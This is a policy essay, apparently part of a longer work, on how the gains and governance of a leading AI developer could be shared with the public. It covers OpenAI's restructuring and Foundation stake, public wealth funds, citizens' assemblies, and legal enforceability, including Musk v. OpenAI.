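The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps. Every shareholder now holds ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value, as the newsletter Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. The OpenAI Foundation received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that might bring it more shares later. Microsoft, employees and other investors received the rest. The main argument for the exchange was that the nonprofit would get money sooner. Under the cap, it might have waited decades for any large payment. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

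### What the nonprofit gets under each design

Suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, so they can receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually produces *V* for its owners, the nonprofit gets *V* − $1 trillion under the cap (or nothing if *V* is less than $1 trillion), whereas with a 26% stake it gets 0.26 × *V*.

| Total value to owners | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
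|---|---:|---:|
| $500 billion (modest success) | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion (break-even) | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $60 trillion (about half of a year's world output) | $59 trillion | $15.6 trillion |

The public does better with the stake in the modest outcome and far better with the cap in the extreme one. The $43.4 trillion difference in the last row is about $5,400 per person worldwide.

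These figures leave out taxes, inflation, the warrant and the share of revenue that Microsoft receives, reportedly about 20%. They also assume a single round of investors and no new shares. In the last row, the Foundation would get $9 trillion if new shares reduced its stake to 15%. If the caps had risen by 20% a year for 15 years, investors could have kept about $15.4 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received $44.6 trillion, still nearly three times what a 26% stake would give it.

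If only the outcomes in the first and last rows were possible, the cap would have the higher expected payment whenever the chance of the extreme outcome was above 0.3%. This is why critics thought the nonprofit had sold too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi argued that the nonprofit had held most of the claims on future profit. Transformer reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

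However, comparing expected dollars makes the cap look better than it is. A charity might do more good with $130 billion today than with an extra $43 trillion in a world that is already very rich. The cap would also have required the company to hand over nearly everything it earned just when it was most able to refuse, whereas the Foundation can sell its shares long before then.

Drafters could combine the two designs, for example by giving the nonprofit 26% of the first $5 trillion and 80% of everything above that. The nonprofit would receive $130 billion in the modest outcome and about $45 trillion in the extreme one. Investors would still gain from every extra dollar.

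### The warrant

The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is meant to help share the company's gains. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it will receive more shares the further the price rises above a set level. OpenAI has not published the maximum number of shares.

The October 2025 valuation was about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make the existing shares worth $5 trillion. Suppose that the warrant covers ten new shares for every 100 existing ones, and that the company settles it by giving the Foundation shares worth the excess over the set price. If the company were worth $60 trillion in 2040, the Foundation's stake would rise from 26% to about 32%, or $19 trillion. To give the Foundation as much as the profit cap would have in that outcome, the warrant would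 have to raise its stake to 98%.

OpenAI says the test is made when the warrant expires, so a company that became transformative in 2030 would not owe the extra shares for another ten years. If the share price passed the threshold in 2032 but fell below it by 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing from the warrant.

### What the Foundation has and gives

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of that year it held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to shares worth $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained and Slashdot quoted. The $167 billion reported in headlines in December 2026 is the sum of these two figures, so it was almost a year out of date. In September, Not For Private Gain had estimated the equity at close to $200 billion. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion,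 although new investors have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage.

Its grants are much smaller. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, and in 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 organizations, most of it through a fund for community groups, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In the eight months to early December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, IT之家 reports. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out that it gave no time frame.

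*Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described the main programmes. The life sciences programme begins with Alzheimer's disease, open health data, and deadly diseases that receive too little funding. The AI resilience programme covers children's safety, protection against biological threats, and testing AI models. Others deal with jobs and community organizations. These choices fit the mission, and Not For Private Gain praised the topics and the people hired to lead the work.

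The coalition's main complaint was that the OpenAI Foundation was giving money away too slowly. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be roughly $10 billion on a $200 billion stake. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which has a different legal status. A new organization would also struggle to spend $10 billion well in its first year, and it would first have to sell shares in a company that isn't yet listed. But the delay is hard to reconcile with Altman's expectation that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of 2026. If he is right, money for AI resilience will be much less useful in ten years than it is now.

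### Charity that depends on the share price

Critics also object that OpenAI's profits limit how much the Foundation can give. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes the charity and the company as tied together "at the ankles". OpenAI presents this link as an advantage, since the Foundation's budget grows with the company's success.

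The link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's share price becomes a problem when the Foundation has to restrain the company. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the Foundation $16.7 billion at the value in the tax filing, more than 16 years of grants at the 2026 rate. Its directors could sincerely believe that a risky release would save more lives than a delay because of the grants it would pay for.

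A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted the attorneys general to move OpenAI's assets to an independent charity. Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that shifted assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. An independent charity's directors would have no role at OpenAI to protect, but the charity would still hold OpenAI stock, so its budget would depend on the share price until it sold.

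The more direct remedy is for the Foundation to sell most of its 26% stake. It would keep its power to appoint directors, but it would have fewer votes to stop shareholders from removing one, and it would give up most of its gain in the extreme outcome. Alternatively, a charter could have one charity hold the stock and make grants, and another oversee the company on a fixed budget.

### Open Global Investment

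Under a cap or a foundation stake, a few directors decide how to spend the public's share. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) examines an alternative in which people and institutions around the world own the leading developer directly. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by a government. The companies would encourage investment from many countries, strengthen their corporate governance and have some protection against expropriation. States could add international agreements where feasible.

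Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He isn't very confident in it, and developed it so that people could compare it with a Manhattan Project or a new international body. Its main attraction is that it relies on familiar law. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarizes his argument that property rights have long been tested in practice, unlike newly invented institutions. Foreign shareholders might also make one country's lead in AI less threatening to others. If Japanese pension funds owned part of an American developer, Japan would share in its success and have less reason to sabotage it or start a rival project.

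One objection to wide ownership is that poor people can't buy shares. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. An equal stake for each of the world's 8 billion people would have cost about $188 per person, or two months' income for someone living on $3 a day. If the company were later worth $60 trillion without issuing new shares, that stake would be worth $7,500, but most of the gain would go to people who were rich enough to invest.

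Governments can buy shares on their citizens' behalf, and Bostrom's model allows foreign states to invest. A country of 80 million people would have needed $15 billion to buy a share of Anthropic proportional to its population. Norway, with far fewer people, could easily afford its share, but a poor country with heavy debts would have to cut spending on schools or clinics to make an investment that might fail.

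Another reply is that the alternatives may be worse for the poor. A national project would owe foreigners nothing, while an open company lets some of them become owners. This is a good argument against a national project but a weaker one against a company that gives shares away. Rich states or the developer could buy shares for the poorest countries, and the model allows such an agreement.

High share prices limit the gains even for people who can afford to buy. If investors already expect a company to become enormously valuable, the share price reflects that, and a buyer gains only if the company does better than expected. Wide ownership therefore spreads the gains best when people buy early. Late buyers still get some insurance, because the shares would probably rise if AI lowered their wages.

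Wide ownership also does not guarantee wide control. Anthropic's founders, for example, kept a majority of the votes on most matters when the company went public. Without the stronger corporate governance that Bostrom calls for, millions of shareholders could own most of a developer and have no influence over what it built. Their ownership also depends on the country where the company operates. A government that thought its survival was at stake might seize the company despite its foreign shareholders.

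### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns assets for a whole population. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in one since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. People receive it whether or not they have savings to invest.

OpenAI proposed a fund of this kind for AI in April 2026. Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in early July by Avcioglu (2026) in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google and Meta would contribute similar stakes. It was unclear whether they would agree, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

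The OpenAI stake would have been worth about $125 per American and would add fairly little to what the government can already collect. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so on $1 trillion of taxable profit the government would be due $210 billion before deductions and credits. A 5% shareholder would get $39.5 billion if the company paid out the remaining $790 billion. A stake has some advantages over a tax, since it gains value before the company reports a profit and is harder for the company to avoid by reinvesting. But it gives the government another reason to protect the company's share price, and it offers nothing to people in other countries.

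The source of the government's shares also matters. Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI might transfer them from the Foundation. If the Foundation still held 26%, its stake would then fall to 21%, and it would lose the whole $42.6 billion. Other investors would lose nothing, and the value would only move from one public body to another. Issuing new shares would instead dilute every owner equally, leaving the Foundation with 24.7% at a cost of about $11 billion.

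Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that on 18 October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to its own Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline the company had not yet disclosed. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations or pay particular groups directly, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that may need bolder measures, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

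If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and each step compounded, growth to $60 trillion would include nine steps. The fund could then hold 23% of the company, close to the Foundation's share of OpenAI. But the board decides whether to make each increase, so the fund might still hold only 5%. Anthropic would also own the fund outright, and the announcement gave outsiders no power to force a payout. Drafters who wanted the promise to hold in the extreme outcome would make the increases automatic and put the shares in a separate trust.

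### Sharing access instead of money

The organization could also give people access to its AI. In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or donate. OpenAI later set a similar aim of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, but neither idea came with an amount or a binding commitment.

If a single organization controlled the best AI systems, it could raise its prices or refuse to sell. Cash payments would then not help people who needed a lawyer, a doctor or a political adviser as capable as the one their government used. A guaranteed right to use the systems would protect them, at least for as long as the organization honoured it.

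The amounts would be small at 2026 prices. If a developer with $300 billion in yearly sales also gave away AI worth 10% of that amount, split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get $3.75 worth a year. That would buy about 94,000 tokens of output from Claude Fable 5.2, roughly the length of a short novel. The share would become much more valuable if AI could do most paid work and computing power got cheaper.

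Many people would also need help to use it. The OpenAI Foundation began to publish work on this in September 2026, including projects on voice-based AI and on forecasts for smallholder farmers. Such projects can help people who don't read well or can't afford a computer, but they are grants for particular uses and give nobody a right to the most capable models. Any such right would have limits, because developers can't safely give everyone a system that can break into other people's computers.

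Access is also easier to withdraw than money already paid. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its most advanced models to comply with a US export control directive, and it was about to restore them when Avcioglu wrote on 2 July. A country that had accepted AI services instead of shares or cash would have had no other share of the gains during the interruption. A charter could promise minimum notice and a cash payment for any interruption, but the organization's government could still forbid the service.

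Another choice is whether people may sell their share of the computing power. Allowing sales would let a family that needs food more than AI sell its share to buy food, but rich buyers could end up with most of the computing power. A ban would keep some access for everyone, though some people would have been better off with the money. One compromise would let people rent out their share for a year at a time but never sell it.

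## Giving the affected public a say

Money, shares and access to AI would let people benefit from the first organization without giving them any influence over it. Most of the people its decisions affected would have no vote in it. Even if the organization were American and fully answerable to Congress, the approximately 96% of the world's population who are not American could not vote for anyone who supervised it.

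### Who has a claim to a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to the basic democratic intuition that people without a say are exposed to forces they can hardly control. Fung and Gray point out that many theories of democracy start instead from a fixed group of citizens in a fixed territory.

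Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that the principle, taken seriously, gives nearly everyone a vote. Suppose the organization's directors vote on whether to share a medical AI system with Kenya. If they refuse, life in Kenya goes on as before. If the principle covered only people whose lives the final decision changed, Kenyans would then have no claim to a vote, although they had a great deal at stake. Nobody could list the voters beforehand either, because the list would depend on the result.

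The principle therefore has to cover everyone whom any of the options might affect. But somebody also chose those options, and a different agenda, such as one that included sharing the system with Peru, would affect different people. Goodin concluded that the electorate should include anyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect, which is practically the whole world. This conclusion is much more plausible for an organization with a decisive lead in AI than for a town council, because such an organization could change almost anyone's life.

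Giving affected people a say leaves open how much say each person should have. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people with more at stake should have more votes. One proposal they examine would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A taxi driver could use most of hers on rules for self-driving cars and leave decisions about medical AI to nurses and patients.

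There are three main rival views. One would leave decisions to experts, who are less likely to misjudge whether a model is safe. But how much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress is a question of values, and knowing how to test a model doesn't help much with it. Another would leave decisions to the owners, since they put up the money. This works well when the owners bear most of the losses, but not when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders. (Wide share ownership would help only those who owned shares.)

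The third view is that citizens should decide through their own governments. Countries already have elections, courts and some experience of resolving disagreements, which no worldwide electorate has. This is a strong reason to let national law limit the organization, but relying on national law leaves foreigners dependent on another country's voters.

### From consultation to a right to sue

A charter can give affected people anything from a chance to comment to a power that courts will enforce. The table lists the main options in rough order of strength.

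| Form | What affected people can do | What the organization can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their opinions | Ignore them |
| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence, debate and recommend | Reject the recommendation |
| Reserved board seats | Vote on everything the board decides | Outvote a minority |
| Veto on named decisions | Block those decisions | Decide everything else |
| Right to sue | Ask a court to enforce a written rule | Act freely where no rule applies |

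A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study a question before recommending an answer. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, and 66% of voters chose to remove it in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-person assembly on climate policy "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

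Board seats give people influence over decisions that nobody thought to put to an assembly. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce fills half the seats on the supervisory board, though the chair, whom the shareholders normally choose, can break a tie. If the public held three of the nine seats on an AI developer's board, the public's directors would need two allies to win a vote, but they would also see the board's papers, which might matter more than their votes.

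A veto can be worthless if its conditions are too strict. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the votes. The threshold was roughly 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

A right to sue doesn't depend on turnout or on the directors' goodwill, but it needs an exact rule to enforce. A court could tell whether the organization had sold exclusive use of its best model for more than 90 days, but it would struggle to decide whether a sale had benefited humanity. Charity law usually leaves such suits to an attorney general, so affected people would need an express right to sue.

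### What companies have tried

In 2023 OpenAI offered grants for ways to let the public help decide how AI should behave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and each team received $100,000. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that had more than 72% support among each of Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree about politics can agree on rules for AI. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single survey gives only a weak mandate. OpenAI set up a team to build on the results but didn't commit to any of the proposed rules.

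That team's work led to a larger test, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its systems. The two sets of rankings matched about 80% of the time. They differed most on political, sexual and graphic content and on criticism of conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposed changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. It acknowledged that it hadn't asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

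OpenAI later released data on the values behind people's rankings and in March 2026 was still investing in collective alignment.

Anthropic trained a model on rules written and voted on by members of the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed or merged duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant statements, which left 275. To find statements that both of the main opinion groups supported, they multiplied the share of each group that agreed. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723.

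This scoring partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller support a rule. The rule has 73% support overall but scores only 0.285, so it fails. The method protects only minorities that are large and distinct enough for the software to treat as groups.

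The resulting constitution, the list of principles used in training, shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine measures and did about equally well in language and mathematics. But the effect on Anthropic's products was small. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic added one principle, on respect for people with disabilities. When Anthropic replaced the whole constitution in January 2026, it credited outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for their feedback but mentioned no public vote.

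Later exercises have been much larger but have not given participants more power. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries told an AI interviewer in December 2025 what they wanted from AI. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared job losses from AI. These studies may change what managers think, but Anthropic has no duty to act on them.

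The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also worked on Anthropic's experiment, runs regular discussions across many countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. About 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. By the project's own account in *Democracy and AI*, AI laboratories and several governments have used its work.

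Meta has tried both public deliberation and an outside tribunal. In 2022 it brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss rules for virtual worlds, and in 2023 it held a forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Both were advisory. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company on individual posts, but its members are mostly lawyers, academics and journalists rather than a sample of users. The board has little control over the rules it applies, because its advice on general policy isn't binding. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized the company for acting hastily.

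The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) came closest to discussing the organization itself. Over three months in 2025, it heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. Many participants complained that companies usually consult the public after making their decisions. The commission made ten recommendations, including an independent nonprofit board, an emergency fund for community groups and formal ways to express dissent, but it did not recommend board seats that the public would fill.

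The recommendations Newsday described were not binding, and the commission's work focused on California, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's board thanked the commission but did not accept any particular recommendation. Days later, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for community organizations. The commission may well have influenced how the nonprofit spends money, but there is no public sign that it changed who controls the company.

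International meetings have a similar problem. India's AI summit in February 2026 recorded 600,000 participants, but Brookings noted critics' complaints that it physically excluded civil society groups. Delegations from 163 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting gave more governments a chance to speak, but no power over any developer.

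### An assembly of 1,000 people

Suppose a charter creates a world assembly of 1,000 people. The number of members from each country depends heavily on how the organizers draw them:

| Country | By population | By state | By use of Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 178 | 5 | 72 |
| China | 172 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 42 | 5 | 216 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Tuvalu | 0 | 5 | 0 |

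The population column uses United Nations estimates for 2025. A draw by state divides the seats equally among the UN's 193 members, which gives each person in Tuvalu about 150,000 times the representation of a person in India. The last column is approximate. For India and the United States, it uses the shares of Claude use that Anthropic reported in September 2025. For Britain, it uses the British share of participants in the December interviews (3,219 of 80,508), which Sim reports in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*. China gets no seats because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, although the company's decisions could affect 1.4 billion Chinese people.

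A draw by population fits the all-affected principle best, but nearly half of all states could expect less than one seat. Organizers could guarantee each state one seat and draw the other 807 by population. India would then have about 145 members and the United States 35.

A language requirement can make a fairly drawn assembly unrepresentative. OpenAI's 2025 study required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Suppose that 1.5 billion people read English well enough to take part, including 320 million Americans and 150 million Indians. An English-only assembly of 1,000 would have about 213 Americans and 100 Indians, even though India has more people. Interpreters would solve most of this problem, but software might not. A Philippine team in OpenAI's grant programme found that speech recognition worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages.

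Online recruitment would also exclude the roughly 2.2 billion people without internet access, who by population should hold about 270 of the 1,000 seats. Some of OpenAI's grant teams also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI. The Global Assembly, which discussed climate change in 2021, offers a better method. Its organizers chose 100 points on a map by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups then recruited people near each point in person.

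Governments could also pressure members. If China's 172 members all had to vote as their government wished, a proposal it supported would need only 40% of the other 828 members to reach a majority, while one it opposed would need 61%. Secret ballots would help, because officials couldn't check how anyone had voted, but members might still fear for their families if the assembly reached an unwelcome result. Requiring support from every region would make it harder for a bloc to pass a proposal but easier for it to block one.

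### Speed and control of the agenda

An assembly is too slow for an emergency. The Irish assembly spent about five months on abortion, whereas OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether a serious security alarm is false. Members could still set emergency rules in advance and review afterwards whether staff followed them. A smaller group of, say, 50 members could stay on call for decisions that can wait a few days.

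Control over the agenda is a more serious problem, because the organization could get the answer it wants while appearing to consult everyone. OpenAI chose the prompts and candidate answers in its study. Participants judged sexual content, for example, without having to weigh it against children's safety. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, but argue that these probably made little difference among 275 statements. They also removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because training on a constitution couldn't give a chatbot the means to do so. Removing it was sensible for their experiment, but a public assembly might have wanted to discuss the idea.

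An independent secretariat could choose most of the questions, and members could set aside some of the time for questions of their own. Each side of a dispute could pick some of the expert witnesses. The organization should pay for the assembly several years ahead, so that an unwelcome answer wouldn't put the next meeting's funding at risk. At $10,000 per member, a meeting of 1,000 people would cost $10 million, which is 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation planned to give away in a year.

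AI tools create a newer way to steer the result. Anthropic's interviewer conducts the conversations and sorts the answers according to the researchers' plan, and people check its work. An assembly of 80,000 would need some help of this kind. But an organization that used its own model to question members, advise them and summarize their views could influence all three steps. People may also defer to the model, which increases the danger. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives could. To limit this risk, an assembly could use models from several developers and hold its final votes on texts that members had read themselves.

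### Future people and other minds

If the organization's choices can last for centuries, most of the people they affect may not have been born yet. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving them out doesn't violate that principle, because we can't affect people who live several generations from now. The best-known argument for a view like this is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people are born. Those people can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed.

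Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the organization may ignore future people. A future in which everyone is miserable is worse than one in which different people are happy. Drafters who accept this could protect future people's interests without claiming that those people have been denied a vote. They could appoint a guardian like Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who has advised public bodies since 2016 but can't overrule them. Organizers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060, and these residents gave more weight to long-term needs than the others did.

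A guardian's clients can't correct or dismiss him, so he could present his own opinions as theirs. A power to delay irreversible decisions, perhaps for six months, therefore seems safer than a general veto. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would limit what people may vote about but not, in principle, who may vote. A natural limit would be a ban on abolishing later generations' right to change the rules.

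Animals can't vote either, and some AI systems might one day have interests too. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, and the company has a team that studies the question (Fortune, 2026). Giving AI systems votes would be dangerous even if they were conscious. The organization that trains a model largely chooses its preferences and can run a million copies of it, so it could create as many loyal voters as it needed. A human advocate and legal limits on mistreatment would protect the systems' interests without giving the organization control of the assembly.

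### Which decisions suit the public

Public input is most useful when a decision depends mainly on values, affects many people and can wait several months, and least useful when the decision depends on technical evidence, secrecy or speed.

| Decision | Suitable role for the public |
|---|---|
| How models discuss religion or politics | Regular surveys and assemblies |
| How to share very large profits | An assembly sets the priorities |
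| How much risk of disaster to accept | An assembly sets a ceiling; experts test each model against it |
| Selling one government sole use of the best system | A veto |
| Giving AI systems permanent authority over people | A veto |
| Stopping a dangerous training run | Review afterwards |
| Protecting model weights from theft | None in the details |

The risk ceiling is the hardest of these to apply. An assembly might accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a new model, but nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely. So the experts would have a lot of freedom in deciding whether a model met the standard. They should at least have to publish their estimate and reasons, with any dangerous details removed.

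The veto on exclusive sales would have to cover renewals, so that managers couldn't avoid it by splitting one long sale into a series of short contracts. The charter could also let a quarter of the assembly's members call a vote on any contract they suspected of evading the veto.

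## Making the charter enforceable and deciding who may amend it

A public veto or a pledge of profits is of little use unless somebody can make the organization honour it. Who has standing, the right to bring a particular claim, depends mostly on the legal form of the promise, so the same wording can have very different force in different documents.

| Where the promise appears | Who can usually sue | Main gap |
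|---|---|---|
| A charity's stated purpose | The attorney general, and sometimes a director or donor | Officials may have other priorities |
| A PBC's public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The people it should benefit can't sue |
| A contract | The other party | The other party may not want to |
| A published policy | Nobody | The company can withdraw it |

### Who can go to court

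The people an American charity is meant to help usually can't sue it for neglecting its purpose. The attorney general acts for them, which spares charities constant lawsuits from people who disagree with their spending. OpenAI's restructuring suggests that oversight by attorneys general can work. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the company first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. Delaware's attorney general hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general. OpenAI then announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. This is the department's own account, so it may overstate the department's influence.

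An attorney general also answers to the voters of one state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters there. Californians are about 0.5% of the people OpenAI's mission covers. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, so he is willing to confront the company, but he would be under pressure to give way if a safety measure threatened to drive it out of the state.

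In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the public benefit against other interests. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company, a stake worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A pension fund could easily afford that. But it would have to show more than its own disagreement with how the directors balanced those interests, and most shareholders have no reason to sue over a decision that made them richer.

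A contract depends on the other party's willingness to enforce it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives OpenAI's safety committee the right to approve certain actions. If managers ignored the committee, the Foundation would have to sue the PBC, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. A separate agreement requires the PBC to give the Foundation staff, research and models free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any dispute over what the Foundation reasonably needs. This right is unusually strong, but the Foundation had no known oversight staff in September 2026. Drafters could also let an outsider, such as a public-interest group, enforce contracts of this kind.

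A published policy usually gives nobody a right to sue. California law does attach penalties to one of OpenAI's safety frameworks, and consumer protection agencies can act against a company that lies about what it does, but neither would help much if the company openly withdrew the policy.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the main attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose in court. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached it by building a for-profit business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion in gains, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that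 he also sought to undo OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let most of the case go to trial. She found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had actually known of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The Daily Journal reports that she also refused to end the case over the defendants' argument that Musk sued too late, because his version of events put his claims within the three-year limit for breach of a charitable trust.

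The trial began on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. The nine jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued too late. On 18 May, after less than two hours, they unanimously decided that he had. They found that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. Following the instructions on the verdict form, they therefore did not decide whether anyone had breached a trust or profited unjustly.

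The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected its answer. She accepted it at once and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the court dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims as "untimely". The claim against Microsoft failed with them. Because the claims failed on timing, the court never decided whether OpenAI had breached its charitable purpose, and the case gives little guidance on which donors may sue a charity.

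Musk promised to appeal. Other parts of the case are still open, so he first needs the judge to issue an early final judgment on these claims, and he asked for one on 19 May. A Chinese-language legal review on Mondaq reports that by mid-August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. No appeal appears to have begun since. (Musk's company xAI did appeal in 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

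An appeal court would have to examine the judge's findings, because an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" there, as the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). If Musk won the appeal on timing, the case would probably return to the lower court, which would decide whether OpenAI had breached the trust.

A settlement could prevent that. In July the judge appointed a mediator, and NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* notes that Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. The mediation also covers claims that have not reached a final judgment. Musk controls an OpenAI competitor, so he could drop the charity claims in return for a commercial advantage. The attorneys general could still act. California's attorney general promised not to object to the restructuring,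 but only if OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information, and he reserved his other rights.

Time limits on lawsuits are a poor fit for a charter, because an organization can drift from its purpose in small steps, and the deadline for challenging an early step may pass before anyone sees its importance. OpenAI, for example, created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its later value. Time limits are still reasonable in general, since memories fade and investors need to know whether a company's structure is valid. Delaware law allows a written contract worth at least $100,000 to give the parties up to 20 years to sue. Drafters could use this rule and also require the organization to notify everyone with a right to sue whenever it changes its structure.

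### The locks in the California memorandum

The memorandum avoids some of these problems because it states who made each promise and names the Superior Court in San Francisco as the court that settles disputes. The Foundation and the Attorney General are its only parties, and neither can end it without the other's written consent.

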